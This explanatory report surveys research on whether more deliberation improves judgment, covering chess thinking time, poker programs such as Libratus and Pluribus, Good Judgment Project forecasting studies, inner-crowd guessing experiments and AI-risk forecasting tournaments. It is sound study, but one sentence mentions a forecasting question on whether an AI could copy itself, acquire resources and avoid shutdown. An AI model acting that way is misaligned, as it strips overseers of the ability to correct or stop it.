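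In the same matches, players erred more often on slow moves, but the errors were smaller. A measure that records only whether a player found the best move misses this benefit, because it counts a slight inaccuracy and the loss of a queen as equally bad. When Sunde and colleagues repeated their analysis with the loss measured in pawns, slower moves were still worse, but the selection problem remained.

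### Do players spend their time where it helps?

In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used 12.5 million games from the website Lichess to test whether players think longest where thought is most useful. If they do, slow moves will come disproportionately from positions in which a quick answer would have been wrong.

For each position, the researchers had Stockfish choose a move after looking just one step ahead and again after searching to depth 15. They measured the value of the extra computation by how much the deeper search's choice improved the chance of winning. The improvement was zero when both searches chose the same move, but it could be almost the difference between losing and winning when the deeper search avoided a checkmate that the shallower one had missed.

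In all 11 time controls, players spent longer when this value was higher. As the value rose from zero to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted more than weaker ones, although the difference was modest.

A player can't know what a calculation will reveal before doing it, so the researchers also estimated the expected value of thinking longer. This is high when several moves look similar and further search could easily reorder them. It predicted thinking time better than the value in hindsight did. Players even spent longer in positions where their first choice turned out to be correct, if there had been good reason to doubt it, so the extra time was reasonable even though it proved unnecessary.

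Russek and colleagues also measured how much players reduced their chances of winning by using up time on their clocks. This loss grew faster than the time spent and was greater when little time remained. A player who took account of it would think longer when thinking was more valuable, but each further increase in value would add less time. Real players roughly followed this pattern, but they adjusted less to their remaining time than the calculation recommended, so their use of time was not optimal.

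The study explains how thinking can help even though slow moves look bad. It used Stockfish's search in place of the players' own thinking, so it doesn't measure how much each extra second improved their moves. The comparisons between time controls are more useful for that.

### How poker programs search

*DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a program for two-player poker, notes that the mathematician John von Neumann thought chess was a poor model of real life, where one must ask "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share up to five public cards, and there are four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount they have.

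The ordinary chess method of looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions does not work in games with hidden cards. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) explain in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that a position in such games has no fixed value, because its value depends on how the players got there and what they would have done with other cards.

They illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one whenever somebody plays scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice earns zero on average. A program that looks one step ahead will therefore calculate three equal scores and may play rock every time. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every round.

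Their solution lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing on from the point where the search stops. If the program always plays rock, the opponent can now answer with paper, so the program has to find a mixture of moves that holds up against all the replies. The method needs little computing power, and their poker program ran on a four-core processor.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built two better-known programs, Libratus and Pluribus, at Carnegie Mellon University. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017, over 120,000 hands. It worked in stages:

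1. Before the match, it played against itself in a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bet sizes together. After each practice hand, it shifted towards the actions that would have earned more. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint.
2. During a hand, from the third betting round on, it built a much more detailed model of the rest of that hand and solved it. If the opponent bet an amount missing from the model, it added the amount and solved the hand again.
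3. Overnight, it filled in parts of the blueprint for bet sizes that its opponents had used often.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player hold'em. With so many players, it couldn't search to the end of a hand in the earlier rounds, so it looked a limited distance ahead and assumed each player could continue from there in one of four ways. One was the blueprint, the strategy it had computed before play, and the other three were versions of the blueprint that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might be holding, so that its bets wouldn't give away its actual cards.

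Pluribus averaged about 20 seconds per hand when playing against copies of itself, and ran on 28 processor cores. Its training cost less than $150, compared with about $100,000 for Libratus.

In a talk at the TED AI conference in 2024, Brown said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds in a hand, using search, improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it for 100,000 times longer. He had earlier told Imbue (2023), an AI company, that language-model researchers were scaling up training while keeping the computation spent on each answer fixed, a practice developers have since changed.

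The figure of 100,000 is almost certainly an extrapolation. At Libratus's prices, training for 100,000 times longer would have cost about $10 billion, so nobody can have run the larger model and compared the two. The estimate does suggest that improvements from training had become very slow by the time Brown added search. The ratio could be very different for a program with a better blueprint or for a different game.

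It also compares two ways of reasoning from the same facts. Libratus learned its blueprint from the rules of poker, not from records of human games, so both its training and its search during a hand were deliberation. The only new evidence came from the hands it played against the professionals. Twenty seconds of search replaced an enormous amount of earlier calculation but didn't reveal any hidden cards.

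### A perfect strategy and a shuffled deck

More deliberation can bring almost no further improvement in heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the game. Even an opponent who knew their program's full strategy and exploited it perfectly could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand.

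They called the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime is too short to detect a weakness that small. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 60 million hands, and luck could still plausibly explain a profit of that size.

Luck matters so much because the result of a single hand typically varies by about five big blinds in either direction. When both players play perfectly, the one in the dealer's seat wins an average of about 0.09 big blinds per hand from the other, so the typical swing is more than 50 times as large as the advantage.

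It takes many hands of poker to tell skill from luck. A player with an average advantage of 0.05 big blinds would need to play about 27,000 hands for that advantage to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Pluribus's results covered only 10,000 hands, so Brown and Sandholm used statistical methods to remove some of the luck from them.

A single decision shows why better thinking doesn't remove the luck. Suppose a player has four hearts with one card to come, and will win if it is a heart and lose otherwise. The player can see six cards, and nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance of winning is 9/46, or 19.6%. The pot is £100, the player must pay £20 to stay in, and there will be no more betting.

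A player who guesses that the chance of a heart is 10% will fold, but one who counts the cards will find that it is 19.6% and pay, because winning £100 with that chance and losing £20 otherwise gives an average profit of £3.48. Counting also improves the forecast, from an expected Brier score of 0.167 to the error floor of 0.157. But the next card is already on top of the deck, and a player who could look at it would pay only when it was a heart, making an average profit of £19.57.

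Bluffing works similarly, although the uncertainty comes from a person. Suppose the pot holds £100 after the last card and an opponent bets another £100, holding either an unbeatable hand or nothing. A player with a middling hand risks £100 to win £200 by calling, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent risks £100 to win £100 with each bluff, so bluffing breaks even if the player calls half the time.

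A player can work out these proportions by reasoning, and if the player calls half the time, the opponent gains nothing by bluffing more often. Against a good opponent, though, the chance that this bet is a bluff is still one in three. The player has a better policy but knows no more about which cards the opponent holds.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Thinking helps in poker despite the hidden cards because the rules define every hand an opponent could hold. Before any public cards appear, an opponent's two cards are one of 1,225 equally likely combinations. A program can go through them, work out a plan that does well on average, and check each improvement without seeing another card. weyxie reports a similar benefit for language models in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*. On small made-up games with defined rules, three of Anthropic's Claude models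 performed poorly when they answered without reasoning first.

A program can't tell from the rules how its opponent will play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can get around this by choosing the strategy with the best guaranteed average result against any opponent. That guarantee disappears with six players, and the evidence that Pluribus plays well is that it won. Even with two players, the safest strategy may win much less than one aimed at a particular opponent's bad habits. To learn those habits, the program needs evidence from hands the opponent has played.

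The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in 1921 between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where they don't. Suppose somebody replaces the deck with a box of 100 cards that contains either 25 hearts or 50. A player asked for the chance of drawing a heart might say 37.5%, halfway between 25% and 50%. That answer assumes both boxes are equally likely, but nothing in the rules supports the assumption, and the player can't improve the estimate by thinking for another hour.

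Drawing cards would help the player work out which box it is. If the player drew 20 times, putting the card back and shuffling each time, and saw five hearts, the result would favor the box with 25 hearts by nearly 14 to 1. Even then, the player would know only the odds for the next draw. But calculation would be useful again, as in an ordinary card game, because the odds would no longer be unknown.

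Political forecasters usually aren't given a list of possible outcomes. Someone estimating whether a minister will resign has to decide which outcomes are possible, which past cases are comparable and how much weight each deserves. Thinking longer can improve all three judgments. But unlike a chess or poker program, the forecaster has no rulebook to check them against, and an extra hour may produce a more elaborate answer that is no more accurate.

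## Do human forecasters who spend longer predict better?

Political forecasters have no fixed rules to work from, but anyone can score their forecasts once the outcomes are known. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a large forecasting tournament. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for IARPA's questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device before a certain date.

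The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won the forecasting tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who chose which questions to answer and could change their forecasts until a question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, and some to teams that discussed the questions online. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into their own teams.

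Questions in the first two years of the tournament stayed open for an average of 109 days. Volunteers could use that time to think, look things up and wait for news, so the tournament provides a lot of evidence about accurate forecasting, but the effect of thinking is hard to isolate.

### A few minutes per question

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions on a set of 199 questions. On the older Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2, these forecasters averaged 0.30, compared with 0.53 for giving every possible answer the same probability.

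Forecasters who took longer tended to be more accurate. Deliberation time correlated at −0.30 with Brier scores, where lower is better. The number of forecasts a person made per question correlated more strongly, at −0.49. The researchers standardized the scores within each question so that choosing easy questions wouldn't make anyone look more accurate.

They then put both measures into a regression with intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and the number of questions attempted. The coefficient for deliberation time shrank to −0.13, while the one for forecasts per question barely changed, at −0.45. Among people alike on the other measures, an extra standard deviation of deliberation time went with a score only 0.13 standard deviations better.

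It is unclear how long the forecasters spent on each question. Mellers and colleagues recorded deliberation time only in the second year, took logarithms to reduce the influence of very long times, and averaged over questions. They report an average of 3.60 minutes in the text, but in their table they label the same 3.6 as seconds, with a range from 2 to 4. Hundreds of volunteers are unlikely to have fallen within such a narrow range in either unit, so the table probably shows logarithms. If so, 3.6 could mean about 37 seconds (a natural logarithm of seconds) or 66 minutes (a base-10 logarithm of seconds).

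The correlations are the same in any of these units, because changing the unit or the base only shifts or stretches a logarithmic scale. But nobody can work out from the published figures how much an extra ten minutes changes a forecast's accuracy.

It is also not entirely clear what the recorded time measured. Mellers and colleagues describe it in their hypotheses as time spent viewing a question before forecasting. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of 89 correlations between forecasters' characteristics and their accuracy, cites the same paper for "time on platform", the number of sessions multiplied by the median session length. Either measure could include time spent reading news in another browser tab, and would miss any thinking done away from the platform.

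### Who took longer, and what they did with the time

Sunde and colleagues compared each chess player's slow moves with the same player's fast ones. The slow moves looked worse because players slow down when a position is hard. Mellers and colleagues compared different people, so their result is less likely to be distorted by differences in difficulty. It is more likely to reflect other differences between people who take their time and people who don't.

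Teamwork is one such difference. Team members deliberated longer (a correlation of 0.28), but they also shared news articles and challenged each other's reasoning. Because the researchers assigned teams at random, we can be confident that teamwork improved accuracy. They estimated that deliberation time accounted for about a quarter of the improvement, but that assumes the extra minutes themselves made the forecasts better. If a teammate posts a useful article, everyone who reads it will spend longer on the page and make a better forecast, even if they think no harder.

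People who attempted fewer questions tended to spend longer on each one (a correlation of −0.25). They may have had more time for each question or chosen questions on subjects they already followed.

Intelligence is a less likely explanation, because deliberation time was almost unrelated to scores on a test of abstract pattern puzzles. But people who took longer over that test tended to be better forecasters, with a correlation of −0.12 between their time on the puzzles and their Brier scores. They couldn't have learned anything about North Korea from the puzzles. Careful or motivated people probably take longer over most things, which may explain some of the link between time and accuracy.

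When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, which is consistent with that advantage coming from later revisions. Longer deliberation was still associated with accuracy, so returning after more news had arrived doesn't fully explain why people who took longer did better. But forecasters chose when to make their first forecast and could have read the news before making it. Someone who first answered in the tenth week had ten weeks of events to draw on.

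AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes from these correlations that "effort helps" in its summary *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That may be true, but the correlations can't establish it. Atanasov and Himmelstein say that the relationships they review are correlational and more useful for finding good forecasters than for telling forecasters how to improve.

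### Longer explanations

The volunteers' written explanations are another rough measure of effort. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analyzed 55,463 of them, using only each person's first explanation for each yes-or-no question. They compared each forecast with the median of the 11 before it, which largely removes the advantage of answering later.

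The length of a forecast's written explanation had essentially no correlation with the forecast's accuracy (below 0.01 in absolute value), but people who wrote more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24). Luck affects single forecasts more than a person's overall accuracy, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A score based on GPT-4o's ratings of the same explanations, covering 60 features of good and bad reasoning, still had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy across single forecasts and 0.51 across people.

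People who write longer explanations seem to be better forecasters, but a longer explanation doesn't seem to be a sign that a particular forecast is better. Length is also an imperfect measure of thinking time, since someone might think for an hour and write one line. Even so, length easily misled human readers, whose average ratings of an explanation's quality correlated at 0.62 with a measure of its length.

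The quality score was mostly useful for spotting bad forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. From the lowest group to the third-lowest, accuracy improved by 0.09 on the 0 to 1 Brier scale, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. This could be because good reasoning mainly prevents errors such as extreme confidence, and forecasters who avoid those errors lack the information to improve further. But GPT-4o may also be better at recognizing poor reasoning than at telling good reasoning from excellent.

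### Frequent updates and small updates

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how forecasters changed their minds. They used more than 400,000 forecasts from all four years and focused on 515 people who worked alone and updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. These people made an average of two different forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they updated. Superforecasters, once in their own teams, made about five and moved by 11 points.

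The best forecasters made frequent, small updates. In the researchers' model, an untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36 on the older scale. Someone who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7 would score 0.33, and so would someone who changed their forecasts by 10 points at a time instead of 20.

Forecasters who updated often were no better than others on their first forecasts but much better on their last. They also logged in more often, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. Their advantage apparently came from following events, which involves both searching for information and waiting for it to appear.

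People who made small updates had more accurate first forecasts than people who made large ones. They also did better on tests of abstract reasoning, but they didn't click on more news links, and they logged in less often. They probably needed only small corrections because they had started close to the right answer. For example, if a peace deal is going to fail, someone who first gives it a 15% chance has less to correct than someone who starts at 70%.

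If so, telling people to update in smaller steps won't help, and a simulation by Atanasov and colleagues supports this. Shrinking everyone's updates by up to 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate. Making updates 20–30% larger improved accuracy by just 0.3%.

The forecasters who made small updates are the tournament's best evidence that some people get more out of roughly the same news. They may have read more elsewhere, since the researchers could track only the links on their own site. But nothing suggests that they put in more effort, so the finding supports the value of thinking well more than that of thinking longer. Similarly, people who often returned to re-enter the same number were slightly less accurate than others, despite the extra visits.

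### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have equally bad scores for different reasons, and more thought might help only one of them. Satopää and colleagues built a model that divides forecasting error into bias, lack of information and noise. They use a coin game, in which two heads come up 25% of the time, to show how they measure each one.

1. The player who sees the real first toss says 0 or 50%, which averages 25%. The variance of the forecasts is 0.0625, and so is their covariance with the outcome, a measure of how closely the two rise and fall together. All the variation in the forecasts is therefore information.
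2. Another player sees the first toss too, but wrongly thinks that heads comes up 60% of the time. This player says 0 or 60%, which averages 30%. The extra five points are bias.
3. A third player hears the results of two tosses, without knowing that only one of them counts. This player says 100% after two heads and 0 otherwise, which averages 25%, so there is no bias. The variance is 0.1875, but the covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, because the player has learned about only one real toss. The remaining 0.125 is noise.

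On the 0 to 1 scale, the expected Brier score in this game is 0.1875 minus the information, plus the noise and the square of the bias. The third player has as much real information as the first but scores 0.25 instead of 0.125. That player would do better to ignore the tosses.

Real political questions don't have known odds, so the full model uses a hidden quantity, the sum of all past and future signals for or against an event. The event happens if the sum is positive, and each forecaster has an impression of that sum. Bias is how far impressions are too high or too low on average, information is how closely they follow the true sum, and noise is the rest of their variation. Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing about the question, to 1, for someone who knows everything. The model converts impressions into probabilities on the assumption that forecasters don't know about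 their own bias and noise.

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions that were open for no more than 180 days. They coded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. Their main results are for forecasts 30 days before a question was resolved. The table shows how much each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

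| What the researchers compared | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teams instead of working alone, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teams instead of working alone, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

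Lower noise accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gain from training people who worked alone, and for about half of the superforecasters' advantage. The training was meant to reduce bias but had little effect on it. The estimated probability that working in teams reduced bias is at least 99%. The estimated probability that superforecasters were less biased than ordinary trained teams is only 73%.

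The split among bias, information and noise depends partly on a convention. The three effects don't simply add up, because the benefit of removing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has. Satopää and colleagues therefore calculated each component's contribution in all six possible orders and averaged the results. Poor model fit can also be counted as noise, although the method recovered the right values fairly well in simulations.

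### Two months before the answer and one week before

Satopää and colleagues repeated their analysis for each of the last 60 days before a question was resolved. Lower noise accounted for almost half of the advantage of trained teams over trained individuals throughout that period. Lower bias mattered more early in the period, and better information mattered more near the end.

This makes sense because two months ahead there may be little decisive news to find, but a forecaster can still improve by remembering that most governments survive most quarters. Later, more of the relevant facts exist, and a team with several people reading the news has a better chance of finding them. Training, which provided no news, showed no such shift towards information.

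Superforecasters followed a similar pattern, except that about ten days before the end they became more biased than ordinary teams. They ruled out change too early, while there was still time for a surprise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that competition encouraged this. Someone who cuts a 5% forecast to 0.5% gets a slightly better score nearly every time, and may hope to win before one of the rare exceptions happens.

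### How much of the error could thought remove?

The model also compares ordinary forecasters with a perfect one who has no bias or noise and knows everything. For untrained people working alone, it attributes 50% of the possible improvement to noise, 33% to bias and 16% to information. The 83% attributed to noise and bias is not the share of error that better thinking alone could remove, because some of the six orders in which the three can be corrected start by giving the forecaster perfect information, which leaves bias and noise as the only errors.

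For this report's question, it makes more sense to hold information fixed. Untrained individuals scored 0.21. With the estimates for this group, the model's formula gives an expected score of about 0.12 without bias or noise but with the same information. Perfect use of the information they had would therefore have removed about two-fifths of their error. Removing the rest would have required more information.

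Two-fifths is a lot, and it reflects how poorly these forecasters used what they knew. A forecaster who gave every question a 19% chance of change would have scored about 0.15, although nobody knew that rate in advance.

The estimate is only a rough measure of what thinking could do, because the model's components don't exactly match the three uses of time. Deliberation can plausibly reduce noise. For example, a forecaster can average several estimates, or notice that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1. But the model fits a whole group at once, so it also counts lasting differences between people as noise. If one person is always too hopeful and another always too gloomy, an extra hour may not change either of them. Teams can reduce this kind of noise simply because members see each other's forecasts and move closer together.

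Deliberation can also reduce bias, for instance when a forecaster realizes that dramatic headlines have made change seem too likely. But this often requires looking up how frequently similar events have happened, which is search rather than deliberation. Karvetski and colleagues found causal reasoning in 77% of explanations but statistical reasoning, which includes using base rates, in only 19%, so many forecasters may have skipped this step.

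Forecasters normally gain information by searching and waiting. But the model measures information by how well forecasts follow events, so working out the consequences of known facts would count as gaining information too. Searching can also add noise, if a forecaster reads ten more articles and takes the irrelevant ones seriously.

The training experiment is the best evidence that better reasoning causes better forecasts, because the researchers assigned the training at random and the lessons contained no facts about the questions. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10% in each of the four years. Trained people may also have looked for different evidence, but Satopää and colleagues estimate that those who worked alone gained no information, so they apparently used what they had more consistently.

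AI Impacts reports, from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than regular forecasters were 100 days before it. The superforecasters' advantage was therefore larger than what regular forecasters gained from 200 more days of news. Reasoning alone can't explain that advantage, because the superforecasters also had teammates and worked hard.

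Tetlock also advises forecasters to work hardest on questions that are neither "clocklike" nor "cloudlike", because a rule of thumb gets close to the answer on clocklike questions and even sophisticated models do no better than chance on cloudlike ones. This is sensible advice, but the tournament didn't test how much extra time the questions in between deserve, because the researchers didn't randomly assign half of the volunteers to think for longer about the same evidence.

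## What happens when people think or argue again without new facts?

Psychologists have run experiments close to the one the forecasting tournament lacked. They ask someone a question, ask it again without giving them new facts, and compare both answers with the truth.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with 428 people and eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some participants had to make a second, different guess immediately, without warning. Others got the same questions again three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment with 611 Belgian students in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). The table gives the average squared error in both studies, in squared percentage points.

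| Study and timing of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

Second guesses were less accurate than first guesses in every group, perhaps partly because the instructions made people change answers they were happy with. But averaging a person's two guesses gave a more accurate answer than either guess alone, because some of the errors cancelled out.

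The improvement was small. Averaging two immediate guesses reduced the squared error by about 8% in both studies, so a typical miss shrank from about 24 percentage points to about 23. Waiting three weeks before the second guess roughly doubled the gain over the first guess in the original study but barely changed it in the replication. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as another person's guess, and a second guess three weeks later about a third as much.

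### How many other people is one person worth?

A Dutch casino chain provided a much larger test. In late 2013, 2014 and 2015, it invited visitors to guess the number of small objects in a large transparent container shaped like a champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed almost 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Around 60,000 players a year guessed more than once.

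They estimated that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.6 to 2.1 different people. Part of that benefit came from players improving between guesses, perhaps by finding a better method or talking to others. Without this learning, the estimate was 1.5 to 1.6 people.

To explain the limit, van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in a guess into three parts. Everybody shares an average error, μ. Each person also has a lasting bias, which varies between people with variance τ², and noise, which varies from guess to guess with variance σ². Averaging unlimited guesses from one person removes only the noise, so the expected squared error is:

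μ² + τ²

Averaging one guess from each of T people reduces both the noise and the personal biases:

μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Averaging unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess each from T people when T = 1 + σ²/τ², where σ² is the variance of the random noise in each guess and τ² is the variance of personal biases. In the casino data, τ² was about twice σ², so T is about 1.5. Repeated attempts at the bill forecast had a similar limit, because some errors were common to all of them.

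Averaging a player's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% if the player entered both at once, and by about 30% if the guesses were more than five weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so the delay may not have caused the whole difference. After excluding the effect of learning, the researchers estimate that even with unlimited delays, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging two people's.

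Neither kind of averaging removes μ. In 2015, the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was still 86% too high. The geometric mean is the appropriate average here because a few guesses were enormous. Every player could see the container and could probably have come much closer by carefully estimating its volume and the size of a casino chip, but making the same kind of guess again didn't supply that reasoning.

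People might gain more if they deliberately thought differently the second time. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) asked 101 Swiss students to date 40 historical events. They then told half of the students to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and guess again. Averaging the two answers reduced these students' error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points for students who guessed again without these instructions. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's reduced error by 7.1 points.

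White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalyzed the data and found no advantage for the special instructions. The original analysis measured each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, and each repeat counted as zero improvement. Their other answers included both gains and losses, so the median was zero for 29 of the 51 students. When White and Antonakis compared each student's median error before and after averaging, that error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their method in a reply, but the case for it is much weaker than the original figures suggest.

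### More material and more confidence

In other experiments, people got more material about the same case. This counts as new evidence, but it often raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 clinical psychologists and students a young man's case history in four installments. After each one, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

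Paul Slovic found a similar pattern with eight people who predicted horse races for a living. Each predicted 40 races using the 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information he considered most useful. Average accuracy stayed the same. Two people improved, three got worse and three didn't change. All eight became steadily more confident. The later items may have added little because each person had chosen the best information first, but the eight apparently didn't notice. With only eight people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

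Later work supports the general finding. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one, college football experts predicted game results, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use more information.

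Extra facts can make judgments worse. In a betting experiment described in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, although they believed the names helped. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, because the theorem assumes a coherent reasoner.

Other evidence limits how far the overconfidence finding applies. In a 1986 experiment, people had to give ranges they were 90% sure contained the right number. With more information, they gave wider ranges and made better predictions, so they became less overconfident. Political forecasters also did much better than Oskamp's participants. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate as news came in, with only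 slight overconfidence overall. Those forecasters knew they would be scored, and the news was often relevant to the outcome.

In experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, without giving them any new facts. They then gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they had imagined, and their probabilities for outcomes that couldn't all happen added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among open-minded experts, who had generally made better forecasts than those committed to one big theory.

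For example, a forecaster who starts with a 20% chance that the minister will resign might then imagine it happening over the inquiry, a new leak, an illness or a quarrel with the prime minister. If each story seems plausible enough to get 10%, the total rises to 40%, although nothing has happened. More thinking could also correct the mistake, if the forecaster imagined how the minister might stay in office and checked that the probabilities added up to 100%.

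Tetlock's results fit a well-replicated finding that people usually give an event a higher probability when somebody lists the ways it could happen. But psychologists have also found that listing atypical examples can lower the estimate, so the direction of the effect depends partly on which scenarios come to mind.

### Arguing about the end of the world

A group can correct mistakes that a person would repeat alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to estimate the risks that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change pose to humanity.

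*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with four stages. Participants worked alone, then with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the longest questions, so for those they rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts.

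AI experts and superforecasters hardly converged over four months of debate. At the end, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed about AI, as described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were concerned about AI and eleven were skeptical, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The participants typically spent around 30 hours reading, discussing the subject and looking for the sources of their disagreement.

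The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups moved slightly closer, but the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the skeptics'.

These participants also had new facts to discuss, because OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended and GPT-4 shortly before the second project began. But the institute had selected people because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than a random group.

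### Were the deciding facts missing?

Neither side could prove the other wrong because the deciding facts lay in the future, but that doesn't explain why they gave such different probabilities. Two people who know only that a coin is fair should both give a 50% chance of heads, even though it hasn't been tossed yet.

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly keep giving different probabilities for the same event, even if they have seen different evidence. Each would treat the other's probability as information and revise their own until the two matched. People who keep disagreeing must therefore have started from different assumptions, failed to take each other's judgments fully into account, or reasoned badly.

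The second project also directly tested whether missing facts explained the disagreement. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to reduce their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

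The groups agreed more about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Over that period, the skeptics' median probability for a set of very bad outcomes from AI was 30%, compared with 40% in the concerned group. These outcomes included extinction, big falls in population and very low well-being, and this broad definition probably explains some of the agreement. But much of the original dispute seems to have been about how soon AI could become dangerous.

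If both groups had the same evidence and it supported a single probability, at least one group's estimate was far from it. Yet an error of that size would barely affect the Brier score. If the right probability were 10%, each group's error would add only about 0.01 to its expected score. The difference between the two estimates would matter much more to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

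### Did they misread the facts they had?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities the groups had given to the actual outcomes on three AI tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

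| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

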